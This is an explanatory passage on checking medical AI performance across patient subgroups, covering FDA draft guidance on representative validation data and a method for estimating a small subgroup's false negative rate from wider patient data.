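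Many studies do not get as far as considering subgroups. According to *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility of AI*, most AI studies give no reason for their sample size.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, also asks manufacturers for validation data that represent the intended patients, and for the size and limitations of each dataset, according to MedTech Dive's report on the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* reports that the draft also recommends planning the subgroup analysis in advance, which would prevent a team from reporting only the comparisons that turned out well. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The STANDING Together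 recommendations, by Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, likewise encourage developers to check how a dataset's limitations affect different population groups.

When a hospital has too few patients from a minority group, it can use data from other patients to help estimate the group's false negative rate (FNR). In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) multiply the overall FNR by the subgroup's share of missed cases divided by its share of all cases. If Black patients account for 20% of deaths but 25% of missed deaths, their FNR is 1.25 times the overall rate. The method estimates these shares partly from patients outside the subgroup. In simulations with very small samples, it produced estimates where their earlier method sometimes could not.

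The method assumes that there is no pattern difference, meaning that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same untreated risk, whatever their subgroup. The estimates held up in simulations that broke this assumption, but a team trying to find out whether the patterns differ should not rely on them alone.
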